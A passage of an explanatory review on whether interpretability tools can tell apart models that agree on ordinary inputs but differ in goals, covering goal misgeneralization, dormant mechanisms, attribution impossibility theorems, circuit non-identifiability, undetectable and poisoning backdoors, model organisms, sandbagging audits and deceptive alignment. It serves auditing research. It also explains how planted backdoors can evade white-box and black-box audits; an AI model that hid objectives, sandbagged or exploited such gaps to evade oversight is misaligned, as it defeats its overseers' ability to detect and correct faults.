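# Can interpretability tools tell apart models that behave alike but have different goals?

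## Models that behave alike but have different goals

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Its methods turn a network's weights, or the numbers it computes while processing an input (its activations), into something a person can read. Safety researchers hope these methods will expose faults that testing misses. Two networks can give the same output on every input a tester tries and still behave differently on others, either because someone planted a hidden behaviour in one of them or because training happened to produce a different rule. It is unclear whether interpretability tools can detect such a difference. They might mostly describe the task that both networks perform, in which case their explanations would look as convincing for the faulty network as for the sound one.

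Developers normally test a model on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. These are ordinary, or "on-distribution", inputs. The models under comparison agree on all of them, so testing on more ordinary inputs will not tell the models apart. The models may disagree on off-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from training and testing.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with equally good held-out scores. The group examined production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and clinical prediction from health records. They varied only arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, and then ran stress tests, which use inputs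 designed to expose a particular weakness. Models with matching held-out scores behaved differently on these tests.

In an underspecified problem, the data do not favour one rule over another, and something as trivial as the random seed can decide which one a model learns. In the more familiar case, a misleading clue improves the ordinary score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink carried information about the diagnosis, so a model had to use it to do as well as possible on those images.

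Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed the same thing in agents that learn by trial and error from a reward. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which it had to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged competently, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended reward. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the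 gem 89% of the time, although colour and shape had been equally good guides to the reward in training.

### What counts as a goal

A model's goal here means the rule or objective that best predicts what the model does across all inputs, including inputs nobody has tried. This operational definition borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe mental states to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, builds a numerical measure on that idea. Langosco and colleagues likewise infer an agent's "behavioral objective" from its actions. The definition applies to image classifiers as well as game-playing agents, and experimenters can check a claim about a model's goal by running the model on unusual inputs and recording what it does.

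One drawback of this definition is that it makes no claim about what is inside the network. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, instead define a goal as an internal state that forms before the action, can be carried out by different means, and persists while the action is under way. They looked for such states in a 32-billion-parameter coding model as it worked through lists of small programming tasks, and found 122 attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) whose outputs encode the next task. They could read a description of that task from these heads over 90% of the time three tokens before the model began writing the code. When they copied the same encoding into a half-written program in another language, it triggered the same operation in up to 96% of cases, though the language model that judged these trials also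 gave credit for partial matches.

So at least some goals have an internal trace. But these were short-lived sub-goals stated in the prompt, which are very different from a lasting goal that a model conceals. The trace was also redundant. When the researchers cut off the 122 heads from the task description, the model's performance stayed largely intact. It fell sharply only when they cut off 250.

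Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that searching for internal goals can work in general, because networks may realise the same goal in very different ways and part of what makes something a goal may lie in the environment. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow may in effect be searching for cheese without representing cheese. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because running the networks on examples from the two tasks should reveal which is which. The weights therefore do contain the difference, and the experiment shows only that one method failed to extract it.

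Their objections to behavioural definitions are harder to answer. A mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and its behaviour fits all three until someone builds a situation that separates them. Langosco and colleagues met this problem in CoinRun, where "go right" and "go to the tall wall at the end" predicted the same behaviour, and they needed further experiments to favour the first. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) ask a matching question about representations: when do two differently written goals capture the same behaviour? Under an operational definition, goals that capture the same behaviour are the same goal.

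*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may keep failing because it lacks the ability, not the goal, and that an agent with a bad goal may behave well whenever doing so serves that goal. The operational definition handles the second case only because it covers all inputs, and nobody can run a large model on all inputs. Interpretability would be useful if it could predict behaviour on untested inputs, whether or not it found anything inside the model that resembles a goal.

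### Three models that agree on every ordinary input

A toy case separates two problems that are easy to confuse. Take models with three inputs, x1, x2 and t, each 0 or 1. On ordinary inputs x1 and x2 are always equal and t is always 0. Model A outputs x1 and model B outputs x2. Model C outputs

x1 + 2·ReLU(t − 0.5)·(1 − 2·x1),

where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. When t = 0 the ReLU term vanishes and C outputs x1. When t = 1 the term 2·ReLU(0.5) equals 1, and the output becomes 1 − x1, the opposite answer.

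| Model | Output at (1, 1, 0), an ordinary input | Output at (1, 0, 0) | Output at (1, 1, 1) | Gradient on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input changes on its own. It is the simplest form of feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Here it separates A from B at once. B follows an alternative rule, meaning that it uses a different feature to compute the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

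The gradient can do this where testing cannot because it measures what would happen if x1 changed while x2 stayed fixed, which never occurs on ordinary inputs. Shapley values, a family of attribution methods based on a game theory rule for dividing credit, come in two versions that differ in whether they consider such changes. The interventional version sets a feature to a given value and records the change in the prediction. The conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes once we observe the feature's value, given how the features vary together in the data.

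*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) discusses a model that outputs x1 and ignores a correlated input, x2. This model is the same as model A, except that model A's inputs are always equal. Interventional Shapley values correctly give x2 no credit, while conditional Shapley values can mislead. When x1 and x2 are always equal, a short calculation shows that conditional Shapley values split the credit evenly between them for both model A and model B, so they cannot distinguish the two models.

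*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an objection by Aas, Jullum and Løland that interventional values rely on evaluating a model at points that don't occur in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose, with interventional values suited to explaining a particular model's predictions and conditional values suited to learning about the world the data came from. An auditor who has to tell A from B needs interventional values, because A and B differ at points that don't occur in the data.

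Model C, however, has the same gradient as A on ordinary inputs, because the ReLU is flat below its threshold and raising t from 0 to 0.1 doesn't change the output. At t = 1 the gradient does change (the entry for x1 becomes −1 and the entry for t becomes 2 or −2), but an auditor who set t to 1 would see the wrong answer anyway. C contains a dormant mechanism, a part of the network that affects the output only on particular unusual inputs. A backdoor is a dormant mechanism that somebody planted to activate on a specific trigger in the input.

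Anyone who reads C's formula finds the mechanism immediately, so the information is in the model even though no ordinary output or gradient reveals it. But the toy is much easier to audit than a language model. Its formula fits on one line and its eight possible inputs would take a minute to try, whereas a language model has billions of weights and accepts more texts than anyone could run. Alternative rules pose their own difficulties in larger networks, including a theorem that limits what feature attribution can establish, but they leave something active on ordinary inputs for a tool to find. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks on tasks where several rules fit the ordinary data perfectly, and could predict from attention patterns on that data which rule each network would follow elsewhere.

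A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues but does not reveal when asked. It may slightly shape the model's ordinary answers all the time, or it may have no effect until the model has an opportunity to act on it.

### The tools

Researchers divide tools into black-box tools, which use only inputs and outputs, and white-box tools, which also use weights, activations or gradients. Gradient-based feature attribution is a white-box tool that takes a model and one input and returns a score for each pixel, word or field in that input.

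A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a network's activations, using labeled examples such as statements marked true or false. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. For example, on ordinary inputs a probe could read x2 perfectly from the activations of model A, even though model A ignores x2.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labeled data, to represent each set of activations using a few features from a large dictionary. People or other language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The SAE learns its dictionary from the model's activations on a set of training texts, so it can't learn features for a mechanism that is inactive throughout those texts.

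A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers think is responsible for a given behaviour. To find one, they start with a model and a set of inputs that produce the behaviour. They usually check the circuit by activation patching, which means running the model on one input, replacing some of its activations with those from another input, and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. An attribution graph is a related diagram for a single prompt that traces influence from the input words through internal features to the output.

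The logit lens converts activations from the middle of a language model directly into scores over its vocabulary, skipping the remaining layers. The resulting list of words sometimes names a topic the model has not yet mentioned. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) compares the logit lens with several newer methods. The Jacobian lens corrects for how representations change from layer to layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it writes, so auditors can see how the text changes.

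Model diffing compares the internals or outputs of two related models to find what changed between them. Subtracting A's formula from C's leaves exactly the dormant mechanism, but their outputs on ordinary inputs are identical. Diffing therefore depends on what the auditor compares, and also on having a trustworthy model to compare against.

### Model organisms and auditing games

Researchers need models with known faults to test whether any of these tools works. A model deliberately trained to have a known fault is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a proposal from researchers at Anthropic, argued for building them on a large scale. Researchers had almost no hard evidence about the failures they feared most, it argued, such as a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue a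 different aim later. The proposal ranked model organisms by how realistic they are. In the least realistic, researchers train or prompt a model to misbehave, which proves only that it can. The most realistic misbehave even though their training was designed to discourage it. The Anthropic researchers also expected model organisms to serve as a testbed for interpretability, which they then thought was at least several years from being able to evaluate models for deception.

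Evan Hubinger described the auditing game as early as 2019, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post about the thinking of Olah, who then led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher, given only the altered network, has to identify the alteration using interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The aim was to develop tools that could find such faults without having to "get lucky". The game tests whether someone can find a fault they don't already know about, whereas a demonstration by an experimenter who knows the answer shows only that a tool can display the fault. The post also mentions model diffing as one of the team's research directions. Later auditing games have used language models, including a 2025 game in which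 the model had a hidden objective.

### What a fair test needs

A game of this kind can make a tool look better than it is in several ways. The simplest is to leave out benign models. A method that flags every model as faulty will catch every planted fault, so a test needs to include benign models and count how many are flagged (false positives). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on a single correct demonstration reliably restored full performance in models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. It would have looked like an excellent detector if the test had left out benign models, whose scores it sometimes raised as well.

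When faults are rare, even a modest false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor, and a detector flags 90% of the backdoored models and 10% of the sound ones. Among 10,000 models, it flags 90 backdoored and 990 sound, so 11 in 12 alarms are false. Many studies summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random faulty case a higher score than a random benign one; 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. AUROC doesn't account for how rare faults are, so a detector with a good AUROC may still be useless for screening.

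A test also needs a black-box baseline. If an auditor could have found the fault by talking to the model, finding it with a white-box tool doesn't show that the tool adds anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to compare how well an auditor does with and without the tool. Zhong and colleagues went further in *Pando* (2026) and controlled how much an auditor could learn by talking to the model. They trained 720 models to follow hidden decision rules and taught some to explain their rule truthfully, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently describe a false rule. Szablewski and colleagues gave samples of their models' output to a language model that did not know the planted quirk. They dropped one group of models from their main results because the language model could already make a fair guess at the quirk from those samples.

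The prompting baseline can also be unfairly weak. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that one of the released Pando models, which had learned to answer with a single yes or no, gave no reasons when asked for them. Prompting does badly on such a model because training has damaged it in a way that a model fit for deployment would not be. They recommend checking that a model organism keeps its general abilities and that its text and activations still resemble those of the original model. They also recommend removing the trigger to see whether the behaviour stops, since a model that gives the planted answer with or without it has no backdoor.

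Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train 61 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a quirk. They kept the strength of each quirk roughly equal across methods, but the training method still made a large difference to how easily white-box tools recovered the quirk. A tool's high score on one organism may therefore reflect the training method, and it is unclear how far any of these scores carry over to faults that nobody planted.

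Finally, the auditor should be blinded, meaning they don't know what the fault is and preferably don't know whether there is one. In their tests of activation oracles and steering, Szablewski and colleagues had one language model form a hypothesis from the tool's output without knowing the answer, and a second model, which had the answer, grade it. For the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, they skipped the hypothesis and measured how much weight the tool put on words related to the quirk. This doesn't test whether a blinded auditor would find the quirk, because even if a list of a hundred words includes "submarine", only someone who already suspects submarines will pick it out.

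## What theory says can and cannot be told apart

Experiments with planted faults test a tool only on faults that somebody thought to plant. Several groups have instead tried to prove what a whole class of tools can or cannot do on any network. Most of their results are negative. Each result depends on assumptions about the models, what the auditor can see, or how long the auditor can compute, and applies to an audit only where those assumptions hold.

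### The limits of feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied attribution methods that are complete and linear. These methods compare the input being explained with a baseline of one or more reference inputs. A method is complete if the feature scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

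Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties. Integrated Gradients starts at a baseline input, such as an all-black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input and adds up the gradient along the way. It is complete for models smooth enough for this sum to be well defined. SHAP computes Shapley values, usually the interventional kind. The plain gradient is not complete.

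Suppose an auditor wants to know how a model's output would change if one feature changed a little and the others stayed fixed. The auditor has four models, each with a single input z. The ordinary inputs are z = 0 and z = 2, and the auditor explains the output at z = 2 using z = 0 as the baseline. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output at z = 2 minus the output at z = 0.

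| Model | Rule | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Slope at 2 | Attribution at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | z | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 3z up to z = 1, then 4 − z | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| R | 2z up to z = 1, then 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| S | 2 − z up to z = 1, then z | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

P, Q and R agree on both ordinary inputs and receive the same attribution. Yet around z = 2, raising the input raises the output of P, lowers the output of Q and leaves the output of R unchanged. S is identical to P from z = 1 upwards, but its attribution is zero, which a user would naturally take to mean that the feature does not matter.

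The general proof constructs such models, starting from a model that is a sum of one function per feature. Linearity means that a feature's score depends only on that feature's function, and completeness then means that the score equals the function's value at the input minus its average over the baseline. The function can have any shape near the input. Further away, a straight line is added to it, and the slope can be chosen to give the baseline average that a given score requires. This is one equation with one unknown, and it has a solution as long as some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. A model therefore exists for every combination of local behaviour and score.

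A test based on the score alone therefore cannot do better than guessing. Suppose the test should flag falling models, whose output falls as the feature rises, and pass rising models, whose output rises with the feature. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it flags any falling model, and its specificity is the lowest probability with which it passes any rising model. We can build a falling model and a rising model with the same score. The test must flag both with the same probability h, so its sensitivity is at most h and its specificity is at most 1 − h. Flagging every model at random with probability h would do at least as well.

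This is a worst-case result, so the scores do not necessarily mislead for every pair of networks. It requires a model class rich enough to contain the constructed models, such as ReLU networks of moderate size. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For the simple models a·xⁿ − x, with a suitable baseline and the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the true slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time.

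They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and compared the scores with what happened when they varied a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were near chance in almost every case. The gradient and two related local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image test was harsh because the features were single pixels, whereas an auditor who suspects a watermark would ask about a region, and because the version of SHAP used there masks whole groups of pixels at a time.

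*Local Additive Feature Attribution* and other later works loosely describe the theorem as a proof that no method can meet a few reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises it as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong because SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

Their own theorem is that when two features are strongly correlated, no ranking of the features can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties, because equally good models can rely on the two features in opposite orders. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They treat the instability as a defect and recommend averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models. But the instability is useful to an auditor comparing two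 models, because a faithful ranking should differ between models that rely on different features. Averaging would erase that difference.

### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether a group of p features affects the output, an auditor can try n random settings of those features and raise an alarm if the output ever moves. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, the features vary over a range δ, and the smallest change worth catching is ε, the auditor never raises a false alarm and catches a real effect with probability at least

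1 − (1 − (2ε / Lδ)^p)^n.

This takes roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of success with ten features, L = 1, a 5% change in the features and a 1% change in the output. The same formula gives about 210 million runs for twenty features. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and the group proved that no strategy limited to querying outputs and gradients can do much better in the worst case. Repeated queries are therefore practical when the auditor already suspects a few features, such as the pixels of a watermark, but they won't find an unknown trigger that could be any phrase in a long prompt.

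The theorem covers only one input and one fixed baseline, so it does not rule out other ways of telling models apart. Moving the baseline from 0 to 1 in the example above changes the attributions of P, Q and R to 1, −1 and 0, which distinguishes them. But z = 1 is an off-distribution input, and the auditor could have learned as much by running the models on it.

Restricting the class of models also helps. All the common methods recover the behaviour of linear models exactly, which is why interventional Shapley values could separate models A and B earlier. Training might also restrict real networks in a helpful way, but in the group's experiments it did not restrict them enough for SHAP or Integrated Gradients to work.

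The last option is to use more than attribution scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP depend only on the function a network computes, not on how its weights compute it, a property *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls implementation invariance. The theorem does not prevent an auditor from using the weights to work out what the network does on untried inputs.

### Circuits are not unique either

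Circuit analysis examines how a network's weights produce its output. An auditor who compares two networks by extracting the circuit from each is assuming that each network has only one circuit to find.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. It borrowed identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. An explanation of a network is identifiable if only one explanation passes the accepted tests.

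Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, the function of two bits that is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. They tested each possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and checking whether the remainder still gave every correct answer, and 85 passed. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

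They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that carried out the intermediate steps. They tested each match with a form of activation patching, in which patching a neuron had to change the output just as changing the matching step would change the algorithm's answer. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements of steps onto neurons.

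Widening the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

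These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Six hidden neurons form only 64 subsets, so some of the 85 XOR circuits must use the same neurons and differ only in their connections. The networks are also tiny, and nobody has shown what the counts would be in a language model. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should demonstrate it.

Given this result, an auditor who finds one circuit in network 1 and a different circuit in network 2 does not yet have evidence that the networks work differently, because each may contain both circuits. Finding the same circuit in both networks is equally weak evidence that they work the same way.

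An analyst who judges circuits on ordinary inputs also cannot tell when a circuit is missing the dormant part of model C, because the circuit still matches C on all of those inputs. A preference for smaller circuits would favour this incomplete circuit.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could accept any explanation that predicts a network's behaviour and lets people control it, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions. This works for an auditor who defines a goal by behaviour, except when explanations agree on the inputs used to choose them but disagree on others. The counts don't show how many explanations disagree in this way. An auditor can find out by using each circuit to predict the network's output on unusual inputs and then running the network on them.

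### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Feature attribution and circuit analysis fail partly because they discard information. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an auditor who uses all the information in a model could still miss a backdoor. They imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

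They proved two results. One covers any classifier, when the auditor can only run the model. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can plant a backdoor such that no efficient procedure will find even a single input on which the altered model and the original differ. Black-box testing therefore won't detect a backdoor planted by a sufficiently careful attacker, but this method doesn't protect the attacker from an auditor who reads the weights.

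The other result applies to that auditor too. For certain simple models that learn on top of randomly drawn features, the company can run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers, the bank has no efficient way to tell the model from an honestly trained one.

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. All the information is available, and an auditor with unlimited time could use it. The proof also assumes that some well-studied problems about lattices and patterns hidden in random data have no efficient solution. Cryptographers routinely make such assumptions but have not proved them.

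So no interpretability tool can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. How much an auditor should worry about this depends on where the fault came from. The white-box theorem covers two simple kinds of model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the attack extends to other popular training methods. The attack also requires control of the random numbers. A bank could block it by supplying its own random numbers and verifying that the company had trained the model as agreed.

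When a network learns an unwanted rule by accident, no attacker is trying to conceal it, and nothing in ordinary training favors rules that can be found only by solving a hard mathematical problem. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that accidental faults are undetectable.

### When detection is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) obtained positive results in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* by giving the defender an easier task. The defender receives a model and one input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger, not whether the model contains a backdoor.

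In this game, an attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker builds a second function, f*, that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger must be drawn after f is chosen because an attacker who could pick the trigger first could make the two cases look exactly alike, with nothing to show which function was the original.

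Without a limit on computing time, the outcome depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. The defender's best probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost always if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in VC.

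The defender wins by relearning the function. The defender draws a modest number of random inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and uses them to predict the label of the input being checked. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f* is wrong, so the prediction reflects the honest function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the model's label.

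A rarer trigger is therefore easier to catch in this game, although it is harder to find in ordinary testing, because the defender already has the suspicious input and only needs clean examples to compare it with. The game corresponds to a monitor that checks each request as it arrives. Such a monitor doesn't help before release, because nobody has submitted the trigger yet.

The general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. They also proved that, given standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits (networks of logic gates), because an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that a defender learns nothing useful from its description. Large neural networks are flexible enough to raise the same worry,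 though the proof doesn't settle whether training produces anything so scrambled.

Their result on decision trees is closer to interpretability. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits and gives its answer at a leaf. Suppose every input is equally likely, trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor may change at most one answer in 2^40 (about a trillion). If the trigger reaches a leaf after d questions in the honest tree and after d* questions in the altered one, every input that matches the trigger's answers to all those questions also gets the wrong output. Those inputs make up at least 1/2^(d + d*) of the total, so d + d* must be at least 40, and one of the two leaves must be at least 20 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep less than 0.1% of the time, so the defender can raise an alarm whenever an input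 does.

This check looks at how the model reached its answer. It uses no training examples, takes no longer than running the tree once, and needs much less computation than any method that has to relearn the function. It is the best theoretical support for the idea that looking inside a model can do something that examples alone cannot do efficiently, but nobody has an equivalent of leaf depth for large neural networks.

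The researchers worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was interested in backdoors partly because of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system deliberately behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the two and acknowledges that the results are only as useful as the analogy is strong. One weakness in the analogy is that the backdoor's trigger is chosen at random. A deceptive system would presumably misbehave when it saw signs that it was no longer being watched, and no one would have chosen those signs at random.

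Attackers install most published backdoors in language models by poisoning the training data with examples that pair inputs containing the trigger with a chosen response. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who uses only this method cannot give the trigger rule cryptographic protection. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn any rule that the attacker could teach the model this way.

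Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters agreed with the theory. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When the secret key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The defender in this theorem needs inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists won't have. Kaneko says that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that one exists. The result will help most after an incident, when investigators have collected some triggers and want to know which other inputs would activate the backdoor. It doesn't address attacks through other channels, such as the random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues exploited or direct edits to the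 weights.

### Training models to have valid attributions

All these results take the model as given. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, reply that developers could train models for which attributions are reliable. In their view, an attribution must correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model (agreement), and the intervention must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training (validity). Deleting a word to see whether it mattered usually fails the validity condition, because a normal model was not trained on inputs with missing words. Its output may then reflect the strangeness of the input more than what the word contributed.

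Steerling-8B is an eight-billion-parameter language model that learned by filling in masked words. Because it saw masked words throughout training, masking a word is a meaningful way to measure that word's effect. A layer inserted just before the output expresses the score of each possible next word as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, plus a remainder that the concepts don't explain. The concepts come from a library of more than 33,000. Because the output is this sum, the contributions are exact.

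The concept layer contains 4% of the model's parameters, and the model's average benchmark score came within about 10% of those of comparable open models trained with two to sixteen times as much computation. In smaller test runs, the loss in performance did not grow with scale.

This method avoids the theorem about complete and linear methods, at least for the questions the model was built to answer. It measures the effect of masking a word directly on the model, so it cannot be wrong about that effect. In effect, the method queries the model repeatedly and uses a training procedure to make those queries meaningful.

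It is much less useful for telling apart models that agree on ordinary inputs. Training on masked text makes masked text another kind of ordinary input, and the guarantees cover only the kinds of intervention seen in training. They don't cover a trigger that never appeared in the auditor's texts. The exact sum also starts only at the concept layer. A conventional transformer still computes how active each concept is, and it could contain a dormant mechanism that, once triggered, acts through concepts with harmless labels.

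Madsen and colleagues discuss a related failure, in which a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The label is then misleading even though the numbers are correct. They claim to offer "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", not an account of the whole network.

Their method is most useful to a developer who worries that the model will accidentally rely on the wrong feature and is willing to build it this way from the start. They expect weaker guarantees if the developer adds the constraints only in later fine-tuning. An auditor who receives a finished model from someone else has to work with whatever structure its training left.

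## Image classifiers with planted faults

The theorems describe what tools can do on networks in general, but not how well they perform on the networks people train in practice. Between 2018 and 2024, several groups tested this on image classifiers. They trained networks with deliberate faults, applied the tools, and checked the results against the faults they had planted. They most often tested feature attribution, which for images produces a saliency map, a picture in which brighter areas contributed more to the output.

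### Maps of networks with random weights

A saliency map that helps someone debug a network should at least change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), and replaced its learned weights with random ones, block by block from the output end, redrawing the maps at each step. They did the same with smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

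The plain gradient maps changed in both tests, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to highlight large regions of the image. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU, and its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

Integrated Gradients fell in between. Its positive and negative scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several more blocks were randomized. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero in any network, so the outline of the object survives. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

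Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of task had confounded the comparison. Because a standard digit image contains only a digit, the correct map for a trained network highlights that digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. Similar maps are therefore not evidence against the method.

They designed tasks on which the correct map should look different. In one, a network had to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half deleted. In another, each image could contain a digit and an added shape, and one network learned to classify the digit and another the shape. A third task paired two small photographs, only one of which determined the label. In their examples, the trained networks' Guided Backpropagation maps picked out the relevant object and looked nothing like the random networks' maps.

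So Guided Backpropagation does depend on the weights, at least on some tasks, and part of the 2018 result came from the images. This doesn't make it a good auditing tool, because an auditor needs maps that differ between two competent networks that give the same answers. Producing such maps is much harder than telling a trained network from a random one, or the digit-naming network from the shape-naming one, since the networks in those pairs behave differently. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the randomization test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Researchers still use the test as a first check, for example on the maps of a new vision model in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

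### Twenty-four anomalous networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, studied a problem closer to an auditor's. They trained 12 reference networks on ImageNet, all ResNet-50s (a standard image classifier) that differed only in the random seed. They also assembled 24 anomalous ResNet-50s with seven kinds of anomaly. Ten of these were trained in unusual ways that mostly lowered their ordinary accuracy. Three learned from images with added noise ("smoothing"), six from images altered to fool them (adversarial training), and one from images with scrambled textures, which made it rely more on shape.

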